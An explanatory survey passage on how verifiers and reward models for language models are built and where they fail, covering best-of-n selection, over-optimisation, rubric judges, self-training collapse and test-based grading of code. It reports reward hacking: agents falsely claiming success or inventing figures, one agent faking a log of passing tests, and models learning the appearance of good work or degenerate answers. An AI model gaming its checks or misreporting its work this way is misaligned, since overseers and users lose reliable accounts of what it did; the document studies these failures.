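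The simplest way to train a verifier requires only an answer key. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems that Huang's team later used to test self-correction. They trained a GPT-3 model briefly on the problems and had it write 100 solutions to each one in the training set. A program marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer, and a second GPT-3 model learned to predict the mark. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be right, a procedure called *best-of-n* selection. This improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

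An *outcome verifier* of this kind learns from some mislabelled examples, because a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is still marked correct. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of following the argument.

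### Marking every step

The obvious remedy is to mark the reasoning itself. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. The steps came from 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. They trained the verifier on the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. They chose mostly solutions that their current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each, and human labels were likely to help correct it.

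The resulting *process verifier* estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%. When the verifier chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, its pick was correct for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, while an outcome verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote.

The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller controlled comparison. The small verifiers all trained on the same solutions, which the large process verifier labelled in place of humans. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Training on the large verifier's judgements of whole solutions also worked better than training on whether the final answer matched the answer key, which suggests that right answers reached by wrong reasoning were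 part of why answer-key training did worse.

A third kind of verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a score. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write an assessment of a solution and then answer the question "Is the answer correct?" The score is the probability the model gives to the word "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written assessments. To make training examples, the team gave another model a reference solution, asked it to assess a new solution, and kept the assessments that reached the right verdict.

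One of their examples shows how writing out its reasoning helps a verifier catch errors. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both, and a wrong solution gives the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. A conventional verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being right. The generative verifier calculated the bundle price, found the discrepancy and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015. Across GSM8K, using the generative verifier to select among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

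By 2023, process verifiers, which score each step, seemed generally better than outcome verifiers, which score only the result. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that this held in mathematics but not across 14 subjects that also included fields such as law. Across those subjects, conventional verifiers of both kinds performed about equally. Of the four types tested, the generative outcome verifier was the most reliable, and the generative process verifier wasn't competitive.

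Lee and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that long solutions often contain a mistake that the model later corrects, and a process verifier that stops at the first bad step rejects them. Each extra step also gives the verifier another chance to make an error. The second is that people labelled the steps in the mathematics data, but a language model labelled them in the other subjects, and conventional process verifiers were especially sensitive to wrong step labels. So Lightman's result still holds for short mathematical arguments with careful human labels, which are expensive, but it's a poor guide to building a verifier for legal questions.

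Verifiers may also learn to check steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that writes out its reasoning and is rewarded only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. Its judgements of individual steps improved too, presumably because following the steps helps it predict the outcome.

### Drawing until something passes

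With any of these verifiers, a developer can keep sampling answers from a model until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this doesn't make the accepted answer more trustworthy, because the samples are independent. On a given task, an answer that passes on the fiftieth try is no more likely to be right than one that passes on the first.

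This is why the share of accepted answers that are right stays at about 16% in the earlier example of hard tasks, where the generator is right 2% of the time. The share of tasks that get a wrong answer rises from 9.8% with one draw to 60% with ten, so the extra draws mostly replace "no answer" with a wrong answer.

When tasks vary in difficulty, drawing more answers per task lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose that half the tasks are the hard ones above and that the generator is right 20% of the time on the other half. If the system draws once per task, 53% of the answers it accepts are right. If it keeps drawing until every task has an accepted answer, only 42% are right. The easier tasks tend to have an answer accepted within the first few draws, so answers accepted later come increasingly from the hard tasks.

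Stroebl and colleagues saw this happen on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as ground truth. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no amount of computing would have let them match GPT-4o. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free.

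Those models are old, and the false acceptances grew much faster for some than for others. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model as long as the verifier sometimes accepts wrong work.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Best-of-n selection with a graded score can exceed that ceiling because it compares the candidates instead of taking the first one that passes. But searching through more candidates also turns up more answers that the verifier scores too highly. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose until the verifier ranked about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall.

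*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can happen. A generator has three possible answers. It gives a good one 49% of the time, with a true quality of 0.9 and a verifier score of 0.62. It gives a mediocre one 49% of the time, with a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. It gives a bad one 2% of the time, with a quality of 0.4, but an irrelevant feature raises its score to 0.64. The verifier therefore ranks the two common answers in the right order but puts the rare bad one above both. The table shows how best-of-n selection performs with this verifier.

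| Answers drawn (n) | Average verifier score | Average true quality | How often the bad answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

The bad answer wins whenever it appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Someone who tested this verifier on a few ordinary answers would probably conclude that it worked, and its scores alone would show steady improvement down the table.

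This pattern is *over-optimisation*, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have had to provide an enormous number of labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a generator against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

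They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original generator's. For best-of-n selection it has an exact formula, with natural logarithms:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R, counted from the original generator's average, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

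R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α gives the initial benefit of optimising and β gives the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still fit with up to 60,000.

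Larger proxies and more labels gave higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Like InstructGPT, the study tested a penalty for drifting from the original model, but it only had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at the same distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

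Quality falls only when optimisation reaches outputs where the proxy is systematically wrong. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy could learn to reward length. A generator could then produce answers far longer than any the proxy had learned from, where extra length does no good. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

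The labels came from the gold model rather than from people, so these experiments leave out any gap between a label and what a person wanted. Gao and colleagues also thought their generators were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned against extending the curves to models that could.

### Newer tests

How much optimisation a verifier can stand depends on how much it has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

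√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing left to draw on and risks making things worse. The logarithm is discouraging. Leaving constants aside, doubling the achievable gain means making log M four times as large, which would take a developer from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

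Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Some methods train the generator directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality.

Many developers now use a general model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the task. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions this way, with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's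 scores fell by more than 21 points from their peak. A fixed difference in strictness between the two judges couldn't explain why their scores moved in opposite directions.

They tried to fix this by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would work every time. On the science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The score still declined during training, but more slowly. Without the fix, it had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training at that point would have helped more. But a developer can only know where to stop by paying for the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much per token.

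The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a verifier can give wrong scores and still rank every answer correctly, in which case selecting harder does no harm. The harm depends on whether the verifier's errors favour something the generator can easily produce more of.

A model optimised against a verifier often learns to produce the appearance of good work. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning whose answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words while its accuracy dropped by 43 percentage points. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up the expected wording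 but was no more precise at identifying defects.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a generic judge can reward an agent more for writing a good account of a task than for completing it. To fix this, the paper proposes building the judge's rubric from past runs whose real outcome is known.

### Judging an agent that uses a computer

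An agent that books tables or shops online leaves a record of clicks and screenshots, sometimes hundreds of them, and its final message may falsely claim success. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built the Universal Verifier to judge such records. It uses a fixed sequence of prompts to a general model, GPT-5.2 in the main tests, without further training.

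The first prompt writes a rubric for the task without seeing what the agent did, because earlier versions that wrote and applied the rubric in one step tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. Other early rubrics included requirements that nobody had asked for. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, one rubric required ticket information and web links. Some rubrics also penalised a single mistake several times, so the team made each criterion independent of the others. The team estimated that better rubrics accounted for about half of the total improvement.

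The system then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the few most relevant to each. A run with 47 screenshots took 65 calls to a model. The system scores the criteria once from the agent's actions alone and again with the screenshots, since a disagreement may mean that the agent made something up. In one run, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper, but the abstract on the screen gave 2.8%. A separate check looks for unwanted side effects, such as an item left in the shopping cart when the user had only asked about delivery times.

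The verifier gives two verdicts at the end. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned for how it went about the task, and the outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login page it has no password for can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. With separate verdicts, a developer can avoid penalising an agent for a website's failures without telling the user that the job is done. Lightman's process labels were different, since they recorded whether each step of an argument was correct.

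The team compared the outcome verdicts with human annotators' verdicts on 106 runs. The table includes two older judges, each tested with its original model and with GPT-5.2. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Verifier | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
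| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

A pass from the original WebVoyager judge multiplies the odds that the agent succeeded by only about 1.5, compared with nearly 9 for a pass from the Universal Verifier. A better model closed less than half of this gap. The choice of judge can also change an agent's score. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent running GPT-5 scored 90.6% under the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% under the Universal Verifier.

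Rosset and colleagues conclude that their Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, since kappa between annotators was 0.53–0.57. But the annotators judged each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons, and its agreement with them was that high only the second time. On the first set of judgements, its kappa with the annotators was 0.39, against 0.57 between annotators, and it rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. On the second set, its kappa was 0.63. The figures in the table are much closer to the second set, and comparing against that set also puts the older judges at a disadvantage.

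About one in six outcome judgements changed between the two rounds, nearly all from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest used Porsche meeting certain conditions, until the verifier's explanation identified a cheaper one in the same search results. But people can also abandon a sound judgement after reading a confident explanation, and the experiment had no control for this, such as showing annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts. The low rate of false acceptances is more reliable, because it was close to zero in both rounds. People usually agree when this verifier passes a run, and most disagreements are about the runs it fails.

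The team also tried to automate designing the verifier. A human expert had spent three weeks and 32 experiments raising its kappa to about 0.7 on a separate set of 140 runs. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, received the surrounding program and the general design principles, but none of the expert's roughly 2,000 lines of prompts. It reached a kappa of about 0.55 in a day. It mostly adjusted thresholds and patched individual failures, while the expert had read through the failures and drawn general rules from them, such as separating nitpicks from critical errors.

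Starting from the expert's finished version, the agent beat the expert's best score. It is hard to say how much of that gain was real, because the same prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 on different attempts, and both the expert and the agent tuned the verifier on the same runs used to measure it. A second agent checked that no test examples ended up in the prompts, but repeated selection on 140 runs can favour lucky changes even when nothing is copied. The expert's version was at least tested on the 106 runs from outside annotators.

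Measuring agreement on finished runs is also only one way to test a verifier. Wan and colleagues found two others in the robotics literature. One is to train a policy on the verifier's verdicts and measure how well the policy performs. The other is to search for behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task. Rosset's team measured the Universal Verifier's agreement on runs by agents that had not been trained against it. Its false acceptance rate could be much higher for an agent that had been.

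## Can a system improve by training on its own verdicts?

Most of the verifiers in the last section learned from people, answer keys or stronger models, but these aren't always available. An unsolved problem has no answer key, and the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. Several groups have therefore tried training a model on its own verdicts about its outputs.

### The gap that self-training needs

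Whether this can work depends on the generation-verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined as the improvement a model gets from filtering its outputs by its own verdicts. Let π(y) be the probability that the model answers a prompt with y, q(y) the true quality of that answer, and w(y) a weight that depends only on the model's verdict, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution:

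π_w(y) = π(y)w(y) / Σ π(y′)w(y′)

The gap is the difference in expected quality, averaged over prompts:

gap = Σ π_w(y)q(y) − Σ π(y)q(y)

When answers are simply right or wrong and the verdict is pass or fail, the gap depends only on p, the share of answers that are right, and on a and f, the shares of right and wrong answers that pass. For a single prompt,

gap = p(1 − p)(a − f) / (pa + (1 − p)f)

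In the earlier worked example, filtering raises the share of right answers from 20% to 69%, a gap of 49 percentage points.

Self-training teaches the model to produce the reweighted answers directly. Its quality rises by the full gap if it imitates them perfectly, and by less if it doesn't. If the gap is negative, training makes the model worse. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to approve a wrong graph colouring than a right one, so keeping only the colourings it approved would have lowered the share of correct ones from 16% to about 11%.

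The gap is also zero when p is 0 or 1, because a filter can't improve a set of answers that are all correct or all wrong.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models, drawing 128 answers to each question. On mathematics, the larger models had a gap, but most of the smallest did not. On small sudoku puzzles, 8.8% of the answers from Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters were correct, compared with about 26% of the answers it approved. Although a finished sudoku is easy to check, the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing from checking their answers.

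Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Single answers improved, but the chance of finding at least one right answer in many tries fell. The model had probably rejected some rare but correct answers, and training then made them rarer.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

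The same experiments found almost no gap on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but it has no similar way to check a name it has learned wrongly.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the gap between verifying and producing facts develops during training. They invented 150 facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. In most of them the gap closed with more training, but in one small model it never did.

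When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. When the researchers changed a fact, the models produced the new answer but confirmed both the new and old answers as correct. Such a model would be poor at filtering out outdated information.

Frontier models showed a similar pattern when tested on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The facts were stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, in descending order of coverage. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could often verify moderately covered facts that they couldn't produce. They could produce and verify well-covered facts, but could do neither for the most obscure ones.

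These results are compatible with the absence of a gap on trivia, because Davidson and colleagues mainly compared accuracy on two kinds of question. The wrong answers in their verification questions came from outside the model, whereas in self-training the model produces the wrong answers itself and so already finds them plausible. A model's ability to reject wrong answers from outside is therefore weak evidence that it can filter its own.

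### Rewards for agreement and confidence

In an early scheme, described in Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write several answers to each request and score them, then trained it to prefer the answers with higher scores. But a model may score its own answers too generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

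Two schemes that became popular in 2025 train a model without having it give a verdict. In one, the majority-vote scheme, the model answers the same question many times. Every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and the others earn nothing. The scheme only works with answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

The confidence scheme uses the probabilities the model assigns to words as it writes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. One multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Another rewards low entropy, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. A third, called self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary.

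Agreement and confidence often accompany correct answers, but training on them strengthens whatever the model already prefers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question agree. He and colleagues show that if training fully optimised the majority-vote reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the current model, the share p giving the majority answer would become

p′ = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

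where k = exp(1/β) and β is the strength of the penalty. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k. With k = 2, the share goes from 60% to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% in four rounds. If the majority answer is right, accuracy rises with it. If it is wrong and the other 40% of answers were right, accuracy falls from 40% to 4%. Real training takes smaller steps, but *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also derives the same end point, a probability of 1 for the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

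The scheme can still raise the average. Suppose seven questions in ten are of the first kind and three are of the second. The model starts at 54% accuracy and, if training on one question doesn't affect the others, ends at 70%. By then the model always gives the same answer to a given question, so the gap has closed and more training of this kind won't correct the three wrong answers.

He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases the model only became surer of its initial answer. In the other three its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

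### Early gains, then collapse

Training on many questions at once can end much worse than this. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward, using 32 answers to each problem. On two of their three training sets, the model did about as well on new competition problems as one trained on the true answers. The third set, DAPO, had about 17,000 harder problems. On it, the model improved at a similar rate for the first 400 to 600 steps and reached about three quarters of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually gave, but then its accuracy collapsed.

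The majority-vote reward jumped at the same moment. By step 1,200 the model was writing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. This maximises the reward, since identical answers always agree. The over-optimisation is more extreme than the 60% example suggests, because the model abandoned even its original majority answers.

A second case shows that the model may still be able to solve the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows how a model trained the same way answered two science problems. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, and it earned full reward both times.

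Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. They could stop training at the peak, which they located with true answers to 1% of the problems. They could take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the model could no longer change its own targets. Or they could train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could choose without true answers by picking the problems where the model's answers already agreed most often. Training on a very small set of 30 problems was also stable, because the model soon gave the same answer to each problem every time and the reward no longer favored one answer over another.

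Tuning the training settings doesn't seem to be enough to stop a model from getting worse when it trains on its own verdicts. He et al. tried majority voting and four confidence rewards on a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and nearly every setting eventually made it worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. One confidence reward, the product of the word probabilities, favoured very short answers because each extra word lowers the product. Another rewarded low average entropy, which favoured repetition because repeated text is easy to predict.

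### Why many wrong votes do little harm

The 60% example treats each question separately, but a model learns from many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is why majority voting works as well as it does early on. Each update combines the changes from every question in a batch. They found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong majority label therefore barely affects the model's answer to its own question, and wrong labels on different questions mostly cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions.

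They tested this by comparing the direction of each update with the direction that true answers would have given, on a scale where 1 means the same, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Across five models, the figure for majority voting was 1 within the margin of error. They then corrupted about 20% of the true labels for one model and found that the pattern of the errors mattered far more than their number. Corrupting labels at random left the direction unchanged, but choosing them by a rule about answer length lowered the figure to 0.29, and to −0.13 when 31% of the labels were corrupted.

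This also explains how a model can correct a wrong majority answer without being told that it is wrong. Of 66 hard test problems that the original model's majority answer got wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps of majority-vote training, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Training on true answers still helped more, raising majority-vote accuracy on 500 test problems from 74.7% to 84.5% over the same 20 steps, compared with 77.2% for training on the model's own labels.

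The finding does not necessarily contradict the collapse. When a model answers 1 to everything, every question contributes the same error, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per update and reported results up to step 20, or about 5,000 questions. The DAPO run used 16 questions per update, which leaves less room for errors to cancel, and peaked only after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and data, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped before a collapse began. They trained only one model and noticed its outputs becoming sharply more random after step 15.

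### Training a model to judge

A developer who does have true answers can use them to improve the model's judgement instead of its answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses on three Qwen2.5 models. One copy of each model earned rewards for solving mathematics problems. Another also solved problems, but earned rewards only for correctly judging whether its solutions were right. The answer key determined both rewards. The judging examples contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model couldn't do well by approving every solution.

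The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, then accuracy at judging another model's solutions. "Alternating" means that training switched between solving and judging.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Solving, after alternating | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
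|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained to judge solutions became about as good at solving problems as the copies trained to solve them. A plausible reason is that judging a solution often means working through the problem, so the model practises both skills. The models trained to judge also wrote less, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens (words or parts of words) per problem as the copy trained to solve.

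Learning to solve problems did much less to improve judgement. The smallest model got no better at checking its own solutions, and the middle one got worse at checking another model's. But training the largest model to solve problems improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge. That makes it hard to predict what would happen with bigger models, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

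Learning to judge also helped the smallest model choose among answers. After this training, it scored 55.2% on MATH-500 by majority vote and 56.4% when its own verdicts also counted. For the copy trained to solve problems, adding the verdicts lowered the score from 54.2% to 53.0%. The differences are small but in the direction one would expect if practice at judging had turned a negative gap into a positive one.

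### Revising an agent and its evaluator together

Some systems improve an agent by rewriting the program around the underlying model, including its instructions, tools and procedures, while leaving the model itself unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, does this with coding agents that edit their own code. It keeps a growing collection of variants and ranks them by their scores on a coding benchmark. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version relies on benchmark scores instead of proof.

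One of the system's agents produced a fake log of passing tests that it had never run, then treated the log as evidence that its code worked. The system's outside check is a fixed benchmark whose tests run separately from anything the agent writes, so a fake log can mislead the agent about its progress but can't make a broken program pass those tests.

Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no fixed benchmark. For these, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator change along with the agent. The search runs in stages. In each stage, one fixed evaluator grades every agent while the system develops possible replacements for that evaluator. At the end of the stage, a replacement takes over only if it does better than the current evaluator on a held-out set of examples with known answers. If one does, the system deletes the old evaluator's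 grades, because they don't measure the same thing as the new evaluator's.

For paper review, those anchor examples are real accept and reject decisions; for proof grading, human marks; and for code review, patches that people accepted or rejected. If every candidate evaluator's measured score is within η of its true score on the examples, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than its predecessor. This guarantee covers only how well an evaluator judges the existing examples. An agent may learn to write papers unlike any of them, so Iacob and colleagues also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted.

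On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, an agent developed this way passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for one developed with a fixed evaluator. Those scores came from ordinary tests, so they are the best evidence for the method. The results without such tests are harder to interpret. Four AI reviewers accepted, on average, 38.8% of the new writing agent's papers and 21.8% of the older agent's, for about the same search cost. But individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the older agent's papers ranged from 1% to 64%, and no human reviewed any of them. In proof writing, the best new agent scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an existing hand-built system, but it scored 4.03 to 4.08 without the grader that had developed alongside it. It still beat the agent developed with a fixed evaluator.

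Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, removed the labelled examples as well. Their system revises both the agent's procedures and the evaluator's while working on a single task. It sees no benchmark score or reference answer, and relies instead on inspecting what the agent has done. In one example, the task was to produce a budget workbook, and the evaluator at first checked only that the expected labels and headers were there. A revised version read the expense and revenue cells, so the totals could be recalculated.

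A new evaluator replaces the current one only if a fixed reviewer prefers its report to the current evaluator's on the same outputs, regardless of which report comes first. New procedures for the agent are adopted only if a fresh output produced with them wins its comparisons. The system therefore relies on the state of the files and applications, the original request, and a reviewer whose instructions it can't edit. These are weaker than an answer key because the evaluator can still misread a file or the request, but unlike a majority vote, they give the system new information about the task.

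The table shows the share of tasks completed on two benchmarks, one of office workflows and one of banking customer service. The last row gives the results of a separate search that had access to the benchmark's scores.

| Method | Workflows (600 tasks) | Banking (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Red Queen method without labelled examples | 33.7% | 41.2% |
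| Verify by Doing, evaluator never revised | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Search using benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Revising the evaluator added only 1.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each figure is an average of three runs, which typically varied by about two points, so these gains could be due to chance. Without its labelled examples, the Red Queen method did only slightly better than picking the best of six attempts. The search with access to real scores beat every system that relied on its own judgement, by 5.6 points on the workflows and 6.9 on the banking tasks.

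## What does passing a test suite show about an agent's code?

Benchmark scores for code usually come from tests, which give an agent information it can't get by rereading its own patch. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted finished work in all of its runs, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in 44% of them.

SWE-bench, the benchmark that Khullar and colleagues used to study self-rating, takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects. Each task pairs an issue (a reported bug or requested feature) with the tests from the human-written change that resolved it. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change. *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass and must keep passing, which helps catch changes that break something else. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and gets credit only if every test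 passes.

### A wrong fix that passes

Suppose an issue complains that a function for splitting a bill loses money. When it splits 1,000 cents among three people, it charges each of them 333 and a cent goes missing. An agent submits this fix:

```python
def split_bill(cents, people):
    share = cents // people      # whole cents each
    shares = [share] * people
    if cents % people:           # is anything left over?
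        shares[0] += 1           # the first person pays it
    return shares
```

The fail-to-pass test checks for 334, 333 and 333, and the new function returns them. The pass-to-pass test splits 900 cents and still gets 300 each. But splitting 1,100 cents leaves two cents over, and the function adds only one of them, so the shares total a cent less than the bill. A correct function that charged the extra cent to the last person would fail the first test, although the issue doesn't specify who should pay it.

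*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how researchers judge patches, calls a patch *plausible* if it passes a given set of tests and *correct* if it does what the software requires. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the human fix, so it is only known to distinguish those two versions. Measuring which lines the tests run doesn't show that a patch is correct either, because a test can run a line without checking its effect. The two tests above, for example, run every line of the faulty function.

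Wu and colleagues cite a study of older repair programs, which searched through possible edits until the tests passed. Among the edits those programs could make, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Widening the search sometimes meant finding fewer correct repairs.

The same pass-or-fail result can serve as a training reward (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*). A patch earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, and training makes the model more likely to write patches like those two and less likely to write patches like the other six. If all eight pass or all eight fail,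 the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. A bad test therefore harms training most on tasks where some attempts pass and others fail.

### What maintainers would merge

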